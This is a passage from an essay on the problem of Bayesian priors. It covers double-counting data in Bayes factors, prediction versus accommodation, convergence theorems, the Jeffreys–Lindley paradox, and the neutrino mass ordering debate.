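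A hierarchical model avoids this reuse of the data. The statistician puts a further prior on the possible shapes of the original prior and averages over them, instead of choosing the best one. Each toss then enters the calculation once, even though every coin informs the estimates for the others. The further prior also needs a justification. It will often make little difference to the estimates when there are a thousand coins, but with only one coin it matters as much as the original prior did.

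### Bayes factors that reuse or divide the data

Often there are no other coins, and the statistician has little confidence in any particular prior. This causes the most trouble in model comparison. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Yao and Gelman (2020) consider a model with an unknown slope that should be around 1. Widening the slope's prior from a scale of 10 to 1,000 barely changes the estimated slope, but it changes the Bayes factor about a hundredfold.

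The statistician Murray Aitkin proposed the posterior Bayes factor to avoid this problem. It averages the likelihood over the posterior instead of the prior, so the width of the original prior hardly matters. For the coin, it is the 3.73 calculated above.

*Rejoinder* (2008), part of an exchange about checking statistical models, helps to explain this figure by distinguishing two mistakes. Checks that plug in the best estimate use the data twice and also ignore the uncertainty in the estimate. Checks that average over the posterior make only the first mistake. Plugging in 0.7 gives the coin a Bayes factor of 5.18, and averaging over the posterior lowers it to 3.73, which is still well above 1.29.

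Aitkin's method can favour the fair coin, but only weakly. If 10 of the 20 tosses are heads, the odds for fairness are 3.7 to 1 under the uniform prior and 1.39 to 1 under the posterior Bayes factor. If 500 of 1,000 are heads, the odds are about 25 to 1 and 1.41 to 1 respectively. The posterior Bayes factor cannot exceed the square root of 2, however many tosses are made. *The Lindley paradox* adds that the fitted posterior appears to predict the data better than even knowing the true parameter would, which is a clear sign of overfitting.

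Counting the data twice can lead to choosing the wrong model in practice. *Model comparison and assessment for single particle tracking in biological fluids* (2014) compares two models of how a microscopic particle moves through a fluid, fractional Brownian motion and a generalised Langevin equation. At their best-fitting settings, the two models matched the simulated data almost equally well. With the posterior as the prior, the comparison strongly favoured the Langevin model, even for data simulated from fractional Brownian motion. But a very spread-out prior that used no data also performed poorly, so avoiding double use of the data was not enough to make the comparison reliable.

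Biologists have had a similar dispute about phylogeography, the study of how populations and species came to live where they do. *Implications of uniformly distributed, empirically informed priors for phylogeographical model selection* (2014), a reply to Hickerson and colleagues, grants that priors informed by the same data may do little harm to estimates, provided the data are strong and the prior covers the values that fit them. The paper argues that the danger is greater in model choice, where the marginal likelihood updates each model's probability. That probability should measure belief after learning from the data, and it is unclear what it measures if the data already shaped the prior.

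Several alternatives to Aitkin's method try to avoid using the data twice. A partial Bayes factor uses some of the data as a training sample to turn a vague prior into a usable one, then compares the models on the rest. With seven heads in each half, training on the first ten tosses gives a factor of 1.66. But the result can depend heavily on the split. If the first half had contained nine heads and the second half five, the factor would have been 0.14, even though the total was still 14.

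An intrinsic Bayes factor deals with this by averaging over many possible training samples, usually the smallest that suffice. If the training samples for the coin are pairs of tosses, a matching pair gives a Bayes factor of 0.97 on the other 18 tosses, and a pair with one head and one tail gives 1.93. The average over all 190 pairs is 1.39.

O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor does not split the data at all. It uses the whole likelihood but raises it to a small power b to represent a training sample, and then divides that part out:

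$$\frac{\int L(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int L(\theta)^{b}\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

Doing the same for the fair coin and taking the ratio gives 1.58 when b is 1/20, the weight of a single toss, and 1.66 when b is ½. *Error and Inference* (2011), a Bayesian commentary on frequentist philosophy, holds that a Bayesian should in principle use the data only once, to construct the posterior. But it cites O'Hagan's method as evidence that a whole data set can contribute to both model choice and estimation without a strict division between them. For the coin, all three methods give ratios much closer to 1.29 than Aitkin's does, except under the lopsided split. They replace the choice of how wide to make the prior with the choice of how much data to use for training, which is also somewhat arbitrary.

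### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have a version of the same dispute about whole theories. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without such design. A theory can therefore predict facts that were already known. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity predicted the slow drift in Mercury's orbit, because the drift seemingly played no part in the theory's construction.

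Accommodated facts, those used to build a hypothesis, can still be evidence for it. The philosopher Ronald Giere denied this because such facts never had a chance to refute the hypothesis. His argument resembles the proof about the fitted coin, but it goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which a teacher averages the test scores of everyone in a class and then states the average as a hypothesis. The teacher would have found a fitting hypothesis whatever the scores were. But a false claim about the average would not have fitted, so the scores support this one as strongly as any data could.

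For the coin, 14 heads in 20 is likewise good evidence that the chance of heads is nearer 0.7 than 0.2. The doubtful step is inferring from this that the coin is biased at all. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, builds an account of confirmation around that step. On his account, data that scientists use to fix a free parameter support the resulting specific theory only for someone who already accepts the general theory behind it, and they give no support to the general theory.

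Worrall's clearest example is the creationist who says that God put fossil-like patterns in the rocks when creating the world in 4004 BC. The fossils give people who are already creationists an excellent reason to prefer this version of creationism, but they give nobody a reason to be a creationist in the first place. Worrall says the same about respectable science. In the nineteenth century, physicists could use the bands of light and dark in a two-slit experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands then supported a wave theory with that wavelength, but not the general claim that light is a wave. Unlike creationism, though, the wave theory had other evidence behind it.

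On this account a general theory can gain support in two ways. Its adjusted version can predict something further, as Newton's theory did when astronomers fitted it to the motion of Uranus and then found Neptune. The data can also follow from the theory's basic idea with no special adjustment. For example, if the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, Mars will appear to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it. An astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre has to add an extra circle to the path of Mars to get the same result.

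Worrall's account is right about the predetermined sequence, where the tosses select one version of the general idea without changing the support for the idea itself. It does not hold for theories that give data only a probability, and Worrall deliberately sets most such theories aside. Suppose the coin had landed heads 19 times in 20. With the uniform prior, the tosses would put the chance of heads close to 0.95 and favour bias over fairness by about 2,500 to 1. The same tosses would both set the parameter and support the general model, even though the prior was not fitted to them.

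Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, make this argument against climate scientists who say that agreement with data used to tune a model cannot raise confidence in it. One of their cases is Harvey and Kaufmann's comparison of two families of climate models, one with both natural and human influences on the climate and the other with only human influences. Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to tune the cooling effect of airborne particles in both families. The best-fitting versions all included both influences, so the same temperatures narrowed the range for the cooling effect and favoured the family with both influences. Steele and Werndl hold that a Bayesian should accept both conclusions. They consider the term "double-counting" misleading here because the evidence is used only once and supports both conclusions at the same time.

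They require that the priors over the versions of each model not already take the evidence into account. The priors that produced 5.18 and 3.73 for the coin violate this requirement. The uniform prior satisfies it, even though someone who uses that prior learns about both θ and the model from the same tosses.

In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl (2016) describe a special case in which Worrall's rule does hold. Two models each give an exact value for one quantity in terms of two others, and each has three free parameters. All versions of both models start out equally probable. Three data points eliminate all but one version of each model, and the odds between the models stay even. A fourth point then agrees with one remaining version and refutes the other, so the first three points only calibrate the models and the fourth only tests them. This separation depends on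 exact models and a symmetric prior, and neither condition holds for most statistical models.

Prediction impresses people much more than accommodation does, which may seem odd if a Bayesian can do the calculation properly. One explanation comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next will be heads. Another calls all 99 correctly in advance and also says the next will be heads. Most people trust the second person more, because a run of 99 correct calls suggests a reliable method.

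Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone can perfectly predict the 20 coin tosses, and that otherwise they are guessing. If they write down the exact sequence beforehand, the odds that they can predict it rise to about 100 to 1, but writing it down afterwards leaves the odds unchanged. The timing matters because only a correct prediction made beforehand is evidence that the person can foresee the tosses. It matters less when the tosses already show a pattern. The philosopher Marc Lange pointed out that if the 99 tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails, people would trust both forecasts of the next toss about equally.

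Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method does not guard against overfitting. One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the best-fit likelihood and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. For the coin, the subtraction reduces the best-fit ratio from 5.18 to the equivalent of 1.91. The criterion uses the same tosses to fit and score the model, but the subtraction adjusts for this reuse. When we know both theories and can calculate their scores, Hitchcock and Sober think it makes no further difference how anyone arrived at them. If we know only that one scientist predicted what another accommodated, that fact can be a useful clue.

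Most philosophers who see an advantage in prediction now defend something like this weaker view, that prediction is a symptom of some other virtue. Dellsén argues that accommodation can be a symptom of a virtue too, because nobody could have faked the data to suit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. He also says that neither foundationalism nor coherentism gives any role to how someone came up with a claim. If he is right, the objection to a fitted prior must be that whoever chose it has no good reason for it apart from the data it is supposed to help assess, not just that they chose it after seeing the data.

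### Evidence that is already known

The problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980, seems to lead to the opposite conclusion, that data already known cannot confirm any hypothesis. Someone who knows that the coin produced a certain sequence has a credence of 1 that it did so. Conditionalizing on something with a credence of 1 changes nothing, so P(H | D) equals P(H). This would mean that the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before Einstein's theory, gave the theory no support.

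The usual reply is to ask what credences the person would have had without knowing the evidence. This also shows what is wrong with a fitted prior. It comes from someone who has seen the tosses, while the likelihood is calculated as if they were still uncertain. A consistent calculation would take both from the same state of knowledge. The tosses confirm nothing if they are known throughout, and the uniform prior gives 1.29 if they are unknown throughout.

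Steele and Werndl illustrate the error with a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a murder scene and announces that a rich visitor is the most plausible killer. That judgement already reflects the earring and the hair, so citing them again to become more confident would count the same evidence twice. The same error with the coin would be to analyse the 20 tosses as though they were 40 tosses with 28 heads. This gives a Bayes factor of 4.80, which is the 1.29 from counting the tosses once multiplied by the 3.73 from the reused posterior.

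Worrall thinks it is extremely hard to make coherent sense of what someone would have believed without the evidence. This seems too pessimistic for the coin, because hardly any of a person's other beliefs depend on these 20 tosses. The worry is more serious for a theory that scientists developed over decades with the evidence in view. Steele and Werndl note that climate scientists have presumably discarded many possible models for fitting the data badly. Giving the remaining models equal priors, as if they were the only options, would overstate how plausible they were at the start. Their initial probabilities should add up to less than 1. This makes it harder to say how much confidence the remaining models deserve overall, but scientists can still compare them with each other.

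### Changing a prior because its results look wrong

Statisticians often change a prior after seeing what it implies. Yao and Gelman defend the practice. Their example is an experiment whose estimate of an effect is one standard error above zero, which most researchers would regard as very weak evidence. With a flat prior, the probability that the true effect is positive is 0.84, so the researcher should be willing to bet on it at about 5 to 1. Yao and Gelman think that anyone who regularly bet this way would lose money. A researcher who finds those odds absurd must know something that the flat prior left out, namely that effects in such studies are usually small. They suggest that a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one standard error, may be more reasonable. That prior lowers the probability to 0.76, or odds of about 3 to 1.

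Here the researcher uses the results to notice a belief they already held. The belief rests on experience with other studies, and it would have been just as good a reason to change the prior if this estimate had been negative. Yao and Gelman recommend checking the prior with invented results, which the statistician I. J. Good called the "device of imaginary results". If a hypothetical outcome leads to a conclusion that nobody would accept, the prior needs revising whatever the real outcome is.

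But the same practice can easily become fitting the prior to the data. Suppose someone analyses the coin with the uniform prior, finds 1.29 disappointing, and then remembers that coins of this sort tend to favour heads. Switching to a prior on the upper half of the range raises the Bayes factor to 2.48. If six heads in 20 would have reminded the same person that such coins tend to favour tails, they would have got 2.48 either way. In that case the remembered belief gives the new prior no support independent of the data, even if the person holds it sincerely.

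Yao and Gelman accept that revising models in this way conflicts with a common argument for Bayesian inference, that it is logically consistent. A person who revises is not simply conditionalizing from a single set of initial credences. Yao and Gelman prefer to treat a prior as an assumption open to criticism, and they point out that nobody can foresee every way a model will fail. That seems right as a description of good practice, but it also means that a Bayesian who revises a prior cannot defend the result merely by saying that the calculation followed Bayes' theorem.

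### When fitting is circular

*Comment* (2008), from the same exchange as *Rejoinder*, complains that people use the phrase "double use of the data" too freely and that it has no precise definition. Some apply it even to computing a posterior and then finding its peak, though finding the peak only describes that posterior. Mayo (2014) argues that using the data to build a hypothesis matters only if the reuse changes the evidential significance of the fit. This idea can be made exact for priors.

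Write down the rule by which someone goes from data to a prior. Apply the rule to every data set that could have occurred, work out the marginal likelihood that it yields in each case, and add the results together. If the rule gives the same prior whatever happens, the total is 1, because the probabilities of all the possible data sets must sum to 1. If the total is greater than 1, the numbers are not probabilities that any single model could assign. The total also equals the average Bayes factor for bias that a fair coin would produce, so it measures how much support the rule creates on average when there is nothing to find. For 20 tosses the figures are:

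| How the prior is chosen | Bayes factor for bias with 14 heads | Total over all possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, whatever the tosses | 1.29 | 1 |
| Upper or lower half of the range, whichever fits better | 2.48 | 1.82 |
| Posterior from the same tosses | 3.73 | 4.09 |
| Spike at the observed proportion of heads | 5.18 | 6.29 |
| Certainty of the observed sequence | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

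Dividing each Bayes factor by its total gives a value between 0.82 and 1.36. This removes nearly all the extra support that came from fitting, including the million to one in favour of fate.

Fitting a prior is therefore circular when the choice of prior depends on the data being assessed, this dependence pushes the total above 1, and the person claims the resulting support without correcting for the excess. By this standard, priors based on earlier tosses or on other coins are not circular, because they would be the same however the tosses being assessed landed. A uniform prior written down after the tosses is not circular either, if the person would have written down the same one whatever the results.

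To apply the standard, we have to know what the person would have done with different data. Anyone can work this out for a statistician who follows a written procedure. If a physicist tries several measures and keeps the one that makes our universe typical, it may be impossible to work out, even for the physicist. The standard also detects only circularity. If the person who expects heads and the person who expects tails each settle on a prior before the first toss, both have a total of exactly 1, but they still disagree by a factor of about 25.

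## Does more data make the choice of prior harmless?

The usual advice to two people who disagree about a coin's bias is to keep tossing it. Sahlén concedes that this generally brings them to agreement. Many Bayesians see it as the answer to the problem of the priors, because if everyone ends up with the same beliefs, it hardly matters which priors they started with.

The coin example partly supports this. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the estimated chance of heads is 0.68 with the uniform prior and 0.53 with the prior learned from other coins at the mint. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimates are 0.70 and 0.68, and after 70,000 in 100,000 they agree to three decimal places.

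### What the convergence theorems require

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. It concerns two people who see the same sequence of observations, conditionalize on each one, and have priors that assign probability 0 to the same events. Before seeing any data, each should be certain that their forecasts of all future observations will become arbitrarily close.

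The condition about possibility also covers events that involve the whole infinite sequence of tosses. The person who expects any bias to favour heads and the person who expects it to favour tails both give every finite sequence a positive probability. But the first is certain that the long-run share of heads will be at least ½, and the second is certain that it will be at most ½.

Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.7. For the person who expects tails, the Bayes factor in favour of a fair coin is about 400 to 1 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, and about 4,000 to 1 after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Their prior excludes 0.7, so more data only move them towards the nearest value it allows.

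The theorem is also about forecasts, and two people can make the same forecasts while believing different theories. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a result about theories, covering hypotheses that can be stated in a formal language with arithmetic and terms for some observable properties. If any two possible worlds differ in at least one observation, then with probability 1 the credence in each hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false as observations accumulate.

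In *Objectivity and Bias*, the philosopher Belot describes trying to work out the denomination of a fair coin by tossing it, a case where no observation can distinguish the possibilities. No observation can distinguish Norton's two surviving constants, k₁₃₅ and k₁₃₆, either.

Both theorems also assume countable additivity, which extends the rule for summing probabilities to infinite lists of exclusive possibilities. Neither indicates how long convergence will take.

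### Certain of success

In the convergence theorems, "with probability 1" means probability 1 according to the person's own prior. Belot based an objection on this in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013).

Suppose someone sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wonders whether the 1s will ever run out. They give half their credence to the hypothesis that a fair coin is producing the digits, in which case the 1s will almost certainly never run out. They spread the other half over all the sequences in which the 1s do run out. A long enough run of 0s will make them nearly certain that the 1s have run out, until a long enough patch of irregular digits brings that credence back towards zero. If the sequence consists of longer and longer runs of 0s with long irregular patches between them, their credence will keep rising and falling and never settle on the truth, that the 1s never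 run out.

Belot showed that for open-minded priors like this one, such sequences are typical in a topological sense. Roughly, an adversary who could insert a finite string of digits from time to time could guarantee failure, whatever digits came in between. Yet the person's prior assigns probability 0 to the set of all such sequences. A Bayesian with countably additive credences must therefore be certain of avoiding this failure, even though it is topologically typical.

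It is debatable how much this sense of "typical" should worry anyone. In the same sense, a typical sequence of coin tosses has no long-run frequency of heads, though nobody expects a coin to behave that way. But our expectations about coins are themselves judgments of probability, and Belot's complaint is that Bayesians cannot doubt their own probability judgments.

The philosopher Adam Elga replied that Bayesians are committed to this certainty only if they accept countable additivity. A Bayesian who rejects it can have a positive credence in never reaching the truth, and can be as humble as they like. The reply succeeds, but it makes the theorems harder to use as an excuse for an arbitrary prior. Rejecting countable additivity removes the guarantee of success, and even for those who accept it, success is guaranteed only according to the prior in question.

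### Why Bayes factors keep the prior

Model comparison is harder than estimation even when all the conditions hold. With a lot of data, the likelihood has a narrow peak at the best-fitting value θ*, and the marginal likelihood of a model with one parameter is approximately the height of the peak, times the prior density there, times the width of the peak. In logarithms:

$$\ln p(D\mid M)\approx\ln L(\theta^*)+\ln p(\theta^*\mid M)+\ln\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_n\right)$$

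Here σₙ is the standard deviation of the posterior after n observations. The first term grows in size roughly in proportion to n. The third falls by half the logarithm of n, because σₙ shrinks like 1/√n. The middle term, the log of the prior density at the best-fitting value, does not shrink as n grows. For the coin with 14 heads in 20 tosses, the approximation gives 1.27 × 10⁻⁶, close to the exact value of 1.23 × 10⁻⁶.

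Once the likelihood is narrow enough, the prior has little effect on parameter estimates. It is almost constant across the likelihood's peak, and multiplying the prior density by a constant doesn't change the posterior. The prior's height at the peak does affect the marginal likelihood, however. A uniform prior that is ten times wider is ten times lower, so if both priors cover the peak, the wider one gives a marginal likelihood about ten times smaller.

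More data can increase the disagreement between Bayes factors based on different priors. Suppose one person spreads the prior for a biased coin's probability of heads over values from 0.65 to 0.75, and another spreads it from 0 to 1. With 14 heads in 20 tosses, the narrower prior gives a Bayes factor 3.9 times as large as the wider prior does. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ratio is ten, and it stays at ten if further tosses have the same proportion of heads.

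The disagreement is harmless when the data are decisive. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two Bayes factors for bias are about 2 × 10³⁴ and 2 × 10³⁵, so both people have credences in bias that are extremely close to 1. The theorems concern these credences, so they can hold even though the ratio between the Bayes factors never shrinks.

Outweighing the prior takes much more data when the simpler model is true. If the coin is fair, the odds that it is fair typically grow only in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. Making the prior for bias ten times wider therefore has about the same effect as collecting a hundred times as much data.

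### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose a coin lands heads 65 times in 100 tosses. That is three standard errors above ½, and a conventional significance test would reject fairness with a p-value of about 0.003. A uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads gives a Bayes factor of about 11 in favor of bias, so the two methods roughly agree.

A result of 5,150 heads in 10,000 is also three standard errors from ½ and has the same p-value, but the Bayes factor is only 1.1 in favour of a biased coin. With 501,500 heads in a million, it is about 9 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had noticed this kind of conflict, and Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957.

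The reason is that the p-value depends only on how badly the fair coin fits the data, whereas the Bayes factor also depends on how well the bias model predicts them. The uniform prior spreads a biased coin's chance of heads evenly from 0 to 1, so it gives little probability to values as close to ½ as 0.5015. A prior spread evenly over only 0.45 to 0.55 gives those values ten times as much probability, and under it the million tosses slightly favour bias, by 1.1 to 1.

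If the chance of heads really is 0.5015, enough further tosses will lead to the same verdict under both priors. After a hundred million tosses, the same proportion of heads would be 30 standard errors from ½, and both priors would give overwhelming odds for bias. But at any sample size, there are some possible results for which the verdict depends on the width of the prior.

### The neutrino mass ordering

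Physicists have been arguing about a case like this since 2017. Neutrinos are very light particles with three different masses. They change type, or oscillate, as they travel, and oscillation experiments measure the differences between the squares of the masses but not the masses themselves. One difference is about 33 times the other. The two masses that are close together are the lighter ones in the "normal" ordering and the heavier ones in the "inverted" ordering.

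The neutrino masses must add up to at least 0.059 electronvolts (eV, a unit of mass in particle physics) in the normal ordering and 0.099 eV in the inverted one. Cosmologists can set an upper limit on the sum because heavier neutrinos would have made matter cluster less. If that limit keeps falling, it would rule out the inverted ordering before the normal one.

Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, used a prior that draws all three neutrino masses from one distribution on a logarithmic scale, and averaged over the centre and spread of that distribution. They chose a logarithmic scale because, they argued, nobody knew even the order of magnitude of the masses before any measurements. They found odds of 42 to 1 for the normal ordering with an upper limit of 0.13 eV on the sum of the masses, and 2.6 to 1 with only a laboratory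 limit of 6.9 eV.

Much of the effect comes from the middle mass. Oscillation data fix the square of this mass to within a certain margin. On a logarithmic scale, that margin covers a far narrower range around 0.05 eV, where the mass must be under the inverted ordering, than around 0.009 eV, where it can be under the normal ordering. Under a simple logarithmic prior, without the averaging, this difference alone favours the normal ordering by about 32 to 1.

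The same month, Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"*, replied that almost all of the 42 to 1 came from the prior. A logarithmic prior favors widely spaced masses, so it disfavors the inverted ordering, in which two masses nearly coincide. They preferred to start with odds of 1 to 1 and then update on the cosmological data. Earlier analyses that did so had found odds between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. Schwetz and colleagues estimated that the data that gave 3 to 1 would have given about 90 to 1 or more under the logarithmic prior.

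Both sides wanted to start from even odds, but at different stages of the analysis, and neither choice is a mistake in probability theory. Simpson and colleagues point out that their prior treats the three masses alike, so it gives exactly 1 to 1 before any oscillation data. They describe even odds after the oscillation data as "an a posteriori decision, rather than a fundamental prior". Schwetz and colleagues want even odds then because they are asking only what cosmology can reveal about the ordering.

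The dispute resumed in 2022 with tighter limits. Oscillation experiments had also begun to favour the normal ordering, which fitted their results better. This difference in fit, written Δχ², multiplies the odds for the normal ordering by e^(Δχ²/2). Jimenez, Pena-Garay and colleagues (2022), in *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy*, took Δχ² to be 7, which gives a factor of 33. They used both the logarithmic prior and a very different "reference" prior, designed to add as little information as possible to the oscillation measurements. The odds were above 140 to 1 with either prior, and they called the evidence decisive.

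Gariazzo, Gerbino and colleagues (2022), in *Neutrino mass and mass ordering*, tried five priors and found that Bayes factors varied by up to a factor of 33. They also tested whether the priors were neutral by drawing random masses and checking which gap was larger. A broad logarithmic distribution produced the normal pattern up to 16 times as often as the inverted one, while priors on the lightest mass and the two differences produced both equally often. They recommended priors of this neutral kind and put the evidence at 2.7 standard deviations, which they considered inconclusive.

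Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Evident*, repeated the analysis with data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a large galaxy survey. The upper limit on the sum is now 0.0642 eV, well below the inverted ordering's minimum. They tried four priors and found odds between 509 to 1 and about 11,000 to 1.

| Analysis | Prior | Limit on sum (eV) | Odds without oscillation preference | Odds with it |
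|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, 2017 | Logarithmic | 0.13 | 42 | not included |
| Jimenez and colleagues, 2022 | Logarithmic | 0.089 | 138 | 4,553 |
| Jimenez and colleagues, 2022 | Reference | 0.089 | 7.4 | 244 |
| Gariazzo and colleagues, 2022 | Logarithmic | 0.09 | about 175 | roughly 5,000 |
| Gariazzo and colleagues, 2022 | Lightest mass and two differences | 0.09 | just over 5 | roughly 140 |
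| Jimenez and colleagues, 2026 | Logarithmic | 0.0642 | about 530 | about 11,000 |
| Jimenez and colleagues, 2026 | Reference | 0.0642 | about 24 | 509 |

The two sides were closer in 2022 than their conclusions suggest. On the conversion that Gariazzo and colleagues use, 2.7 standard deviations corresponds to a probability of about 0.993, or odds of roughly 140 to 1. These are about the lowest odds that Jimenez and colleagues called decisive. Jimenez and colleagues used a conventional scale for Bayes factors, on which anything above 100 is decisive, while Gariazzo and colleagues used the much stricter standards of particle physics. Most of the 140 came from the oscillation experiments, which contributed a factor of around 30, rather than from cosmology.

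Jimenez and colleagues argue that by 2026 the data outweighed the prior. This is partly right, since every prior they tried now gives odds above 100 to 1. But the odds under the logarithmic and reference priors differed by a factor of about 19 in 2022 and still differ by a factor of about 22 in 2026.

In their fit, the cosmological data favor the normal ordering by a factor of only about 12, estimated by comparing the likelihoods at the smallest sum of neutrino masses that each ordering allows. The reference prior raises this factor to 24, and the logarithmic prior raises it to about 530. If dark energy changes over time, as DESI's results hint, the factor of 12 drops to about 2. They still put the odds under the reference prior at more than 40 to 1 in that case, but most of that comes from the oscillation experiments.

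The 2026 paper also wrongly converts a Δχ² of 9.4 to a factor of 21, when e^(9.4/2) is about 110. If 9.4 is correct, the paper's odds are about five times too low. *Lessons from the first JUNO results* (2026) reports a Δχ² of 9.4 from a global fit, but only 4.6, a factor of about 10, without atmospheric neutrino data.

A more serious worry is that the cosmological data fit neither ordering well. *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape* (2025) describes an analysis of DESI's first data release that allowed the effective sum of the neutrino masses to go below zero. The resulting estimate was negative, in conflict with the normal ordering at 2.8 standard deviations and with the inverted ordering at 3.3. A Bayes factor only compares the two orderings with each other, so it cannot show that both may be wrong or that the cosmological model may be wrong.

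Oscillation experiments may settle the question without any prior over the masses. JUNO, a detector in China that measures antineutrinos from nuclear reactors, has started to contribute. *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments* (2026) describes a 2.1 standard deviation preference for the normal ordering when physicists combine JUNO's data with results from the Daya Bay reactor experiment and particle accelerators. *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?* (2026) reanalysed this combination and put the preference at 2.1 or 2.2 standard deviations, depending on which summary of the accelerator data it used.

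### Did either side fit its prior?

There is little reason to think that either side would have chosen a different prior if the data it was assessing had been different. Simpson and colleagues knew the oscillation results and the cosmological limits when they wrote, but they did not mention them in their argument for a logarithmic scale, which would have been just as good if the limits had been looser. Schwetz and colleagues did use oscillation data to decide where to set even odds, but they then assessed the cosmological data. This is no worse than using the first ten tosses of a coin to set a prior for the next ten.

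The 2026 paper comes closer, because it uses the data to score the priors themselves. The DESI likelihood favours the logarithmic prior over the reference prior by about 4,700 to 1, and Jimenez and colleagues describe this as letting the data decide which prior to choose. It would be double-counting to pick the logarithmic prior for this reason and then present its odds of 11,000 to 1 as if the prior had been chosen without looking at the data. They also describe a legitimate version, which starts with equal weights on the two priors and averages over them. The averaged odds are almost the same, so double-counting would make hardly any difference here.

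The score of 4,700 is itself very sensitive to the prior. The reference prior gives most of its weight to heavy neutrinos, so it does worse as the maximum mass it allows increases. Raising that maximum from 0.5 to 1 eV increases the score from 4,700 to about 140,000. Neither maximum comes from the data, so the score largely measures how badly the reference prior does at masses that nobody now thinks plausible. It is weak evidence that the logarithmic prior is right about how neutrinos get their masses.

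Neither side's argument was circular, yet the two sides differed by a factor of about 30 on similar data. Eliminating fitted priors would not have resolved the dispute.

### Working backwards from the posterior

Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, suggests that we require the posterior to converge to the truth and then ask which priors would allow this, rather than choose a prior and hope for convergence. Because conditionalization links priors to posteriors, a rule about posteriors is also a rule about priors. Lin calls this approach forward-looking Bayesianism and summarises it as "Think ahead, work backward". Versions of the idea go back to work by David Freedman, Rudolf Carnap and Abner Shimony between 1963 and 1970.

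Lin's main example is a scientist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. The scientist assumes that if there are any ravens of another colour, one would turn up eventually. Let p* be the prior that all ravens are black, and let pₙ be the prior that the first exception is the nth raven observed. After n black ravens, the credence that all are black is

$$\frac{p^*}{1-(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n)}$$

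Lin requires that in every world the scientist considers possible, the credence in the true answer approach 1 as observations continue. If all ravens are black, the fraction above must therefore approach 1. This requires that p* be greater than 0 and that p* and all the pₙ add up to 1.

The second condition excludes some priors that satisfy the ordinary rule for summing finitely many probabilities. Suppose a scientist gives 0.1 to all ravens being black and 0.9 to there being an exception, but spreads only 0.4 of that 0.9 over the particular points where the exception might appear. However many black ravens turn up, the scientist's credence that all are black never rises above 0.1/0.6, or one in six. The scientist therefore gives 0.1 to a possibility in which they will never converge on the right answer. Lin's requirement rules out this kind of humility, which Elga's reply to Belot allows.

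Blackwell and Dubins assumed countable additivity and derived convergence. Lin instead derives the additivity that the raven problem needs from the requirement to converge. This is an advantage because countable additivity is controversial as a universal rule. For example, it rules out a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, which some philosophers think is possible.

Lin argues that coherence does not require anyone to begin an inquiry with a credence in every relevant proposition. Someone who starts with only a few credences can form others before any new evidence comes in, and can consider where each would lead when doing so. This is a reply to the possible objection that, once someone has a prior, conditionalization determines every posterior and leaves nothing for a further rule to determine.

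In more complicated problems, the requirement can constrain model priors severely. Lin cites a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about fitting a curve to noisy data without assuming any particular kind of curve. Their models are step functions with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on equal steps. Suppose a countably additive prior spreads some probability throughout every model. Its posterior reliably converges to the true curve only if the model priors fall very quickly as the number of steps doubles, faster than ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. This condition is a form of Occam's razor, and a subjective Bayesian has no reason to insist on it. Lin argues that an objective Bayesian who wants the model priors to be as even as possible would have to reject it.

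Lin's method and fitting both let posteriors influence the choice of prior, but they use different posteriors. Someone who fits a prior uses the observed data to pick one that makes a favoured model do well on them. Lin's scientist considers every possible sequence of ravens, including those in which the favoured answer is false, and picks a prior that would lead to the truth in all of them. Because that prior doesn't depend on which ravens are observed, its marginal likelihoods over all possible data sets add up to 1, as they should for an unfitted prior.

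The approach's weakness is that it leaves a great deal open when data are limited. Suppose two scientists both spread their doubts so that each black raven halves the remaining probability of an exception. One starts with p* at 0.1 and the other at one in a million. After ten black ravens, the first has a credence of 0.99 that all ravens are black, and the second has a credence of 0.001. After 30, both are above 0.99. Both scientists satisfy Lin's requirement, which gives no reason to prefer either one's credence after ten ravens.

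The same is true of the width of a parameter prior. Someone could put 99 per cent of the prior for a biased coin on chances of heads between 0.45 and 0.55, and spread the remaining 1 per cent over the whole range. As with the uniform prior, the posterior would converge to the truth whatever the coin's chance of heads. But 501,500 heads in a million tosses would slightly favour bias under this prior, and would favour fairness by about 9 to 1 under the uniform prior.

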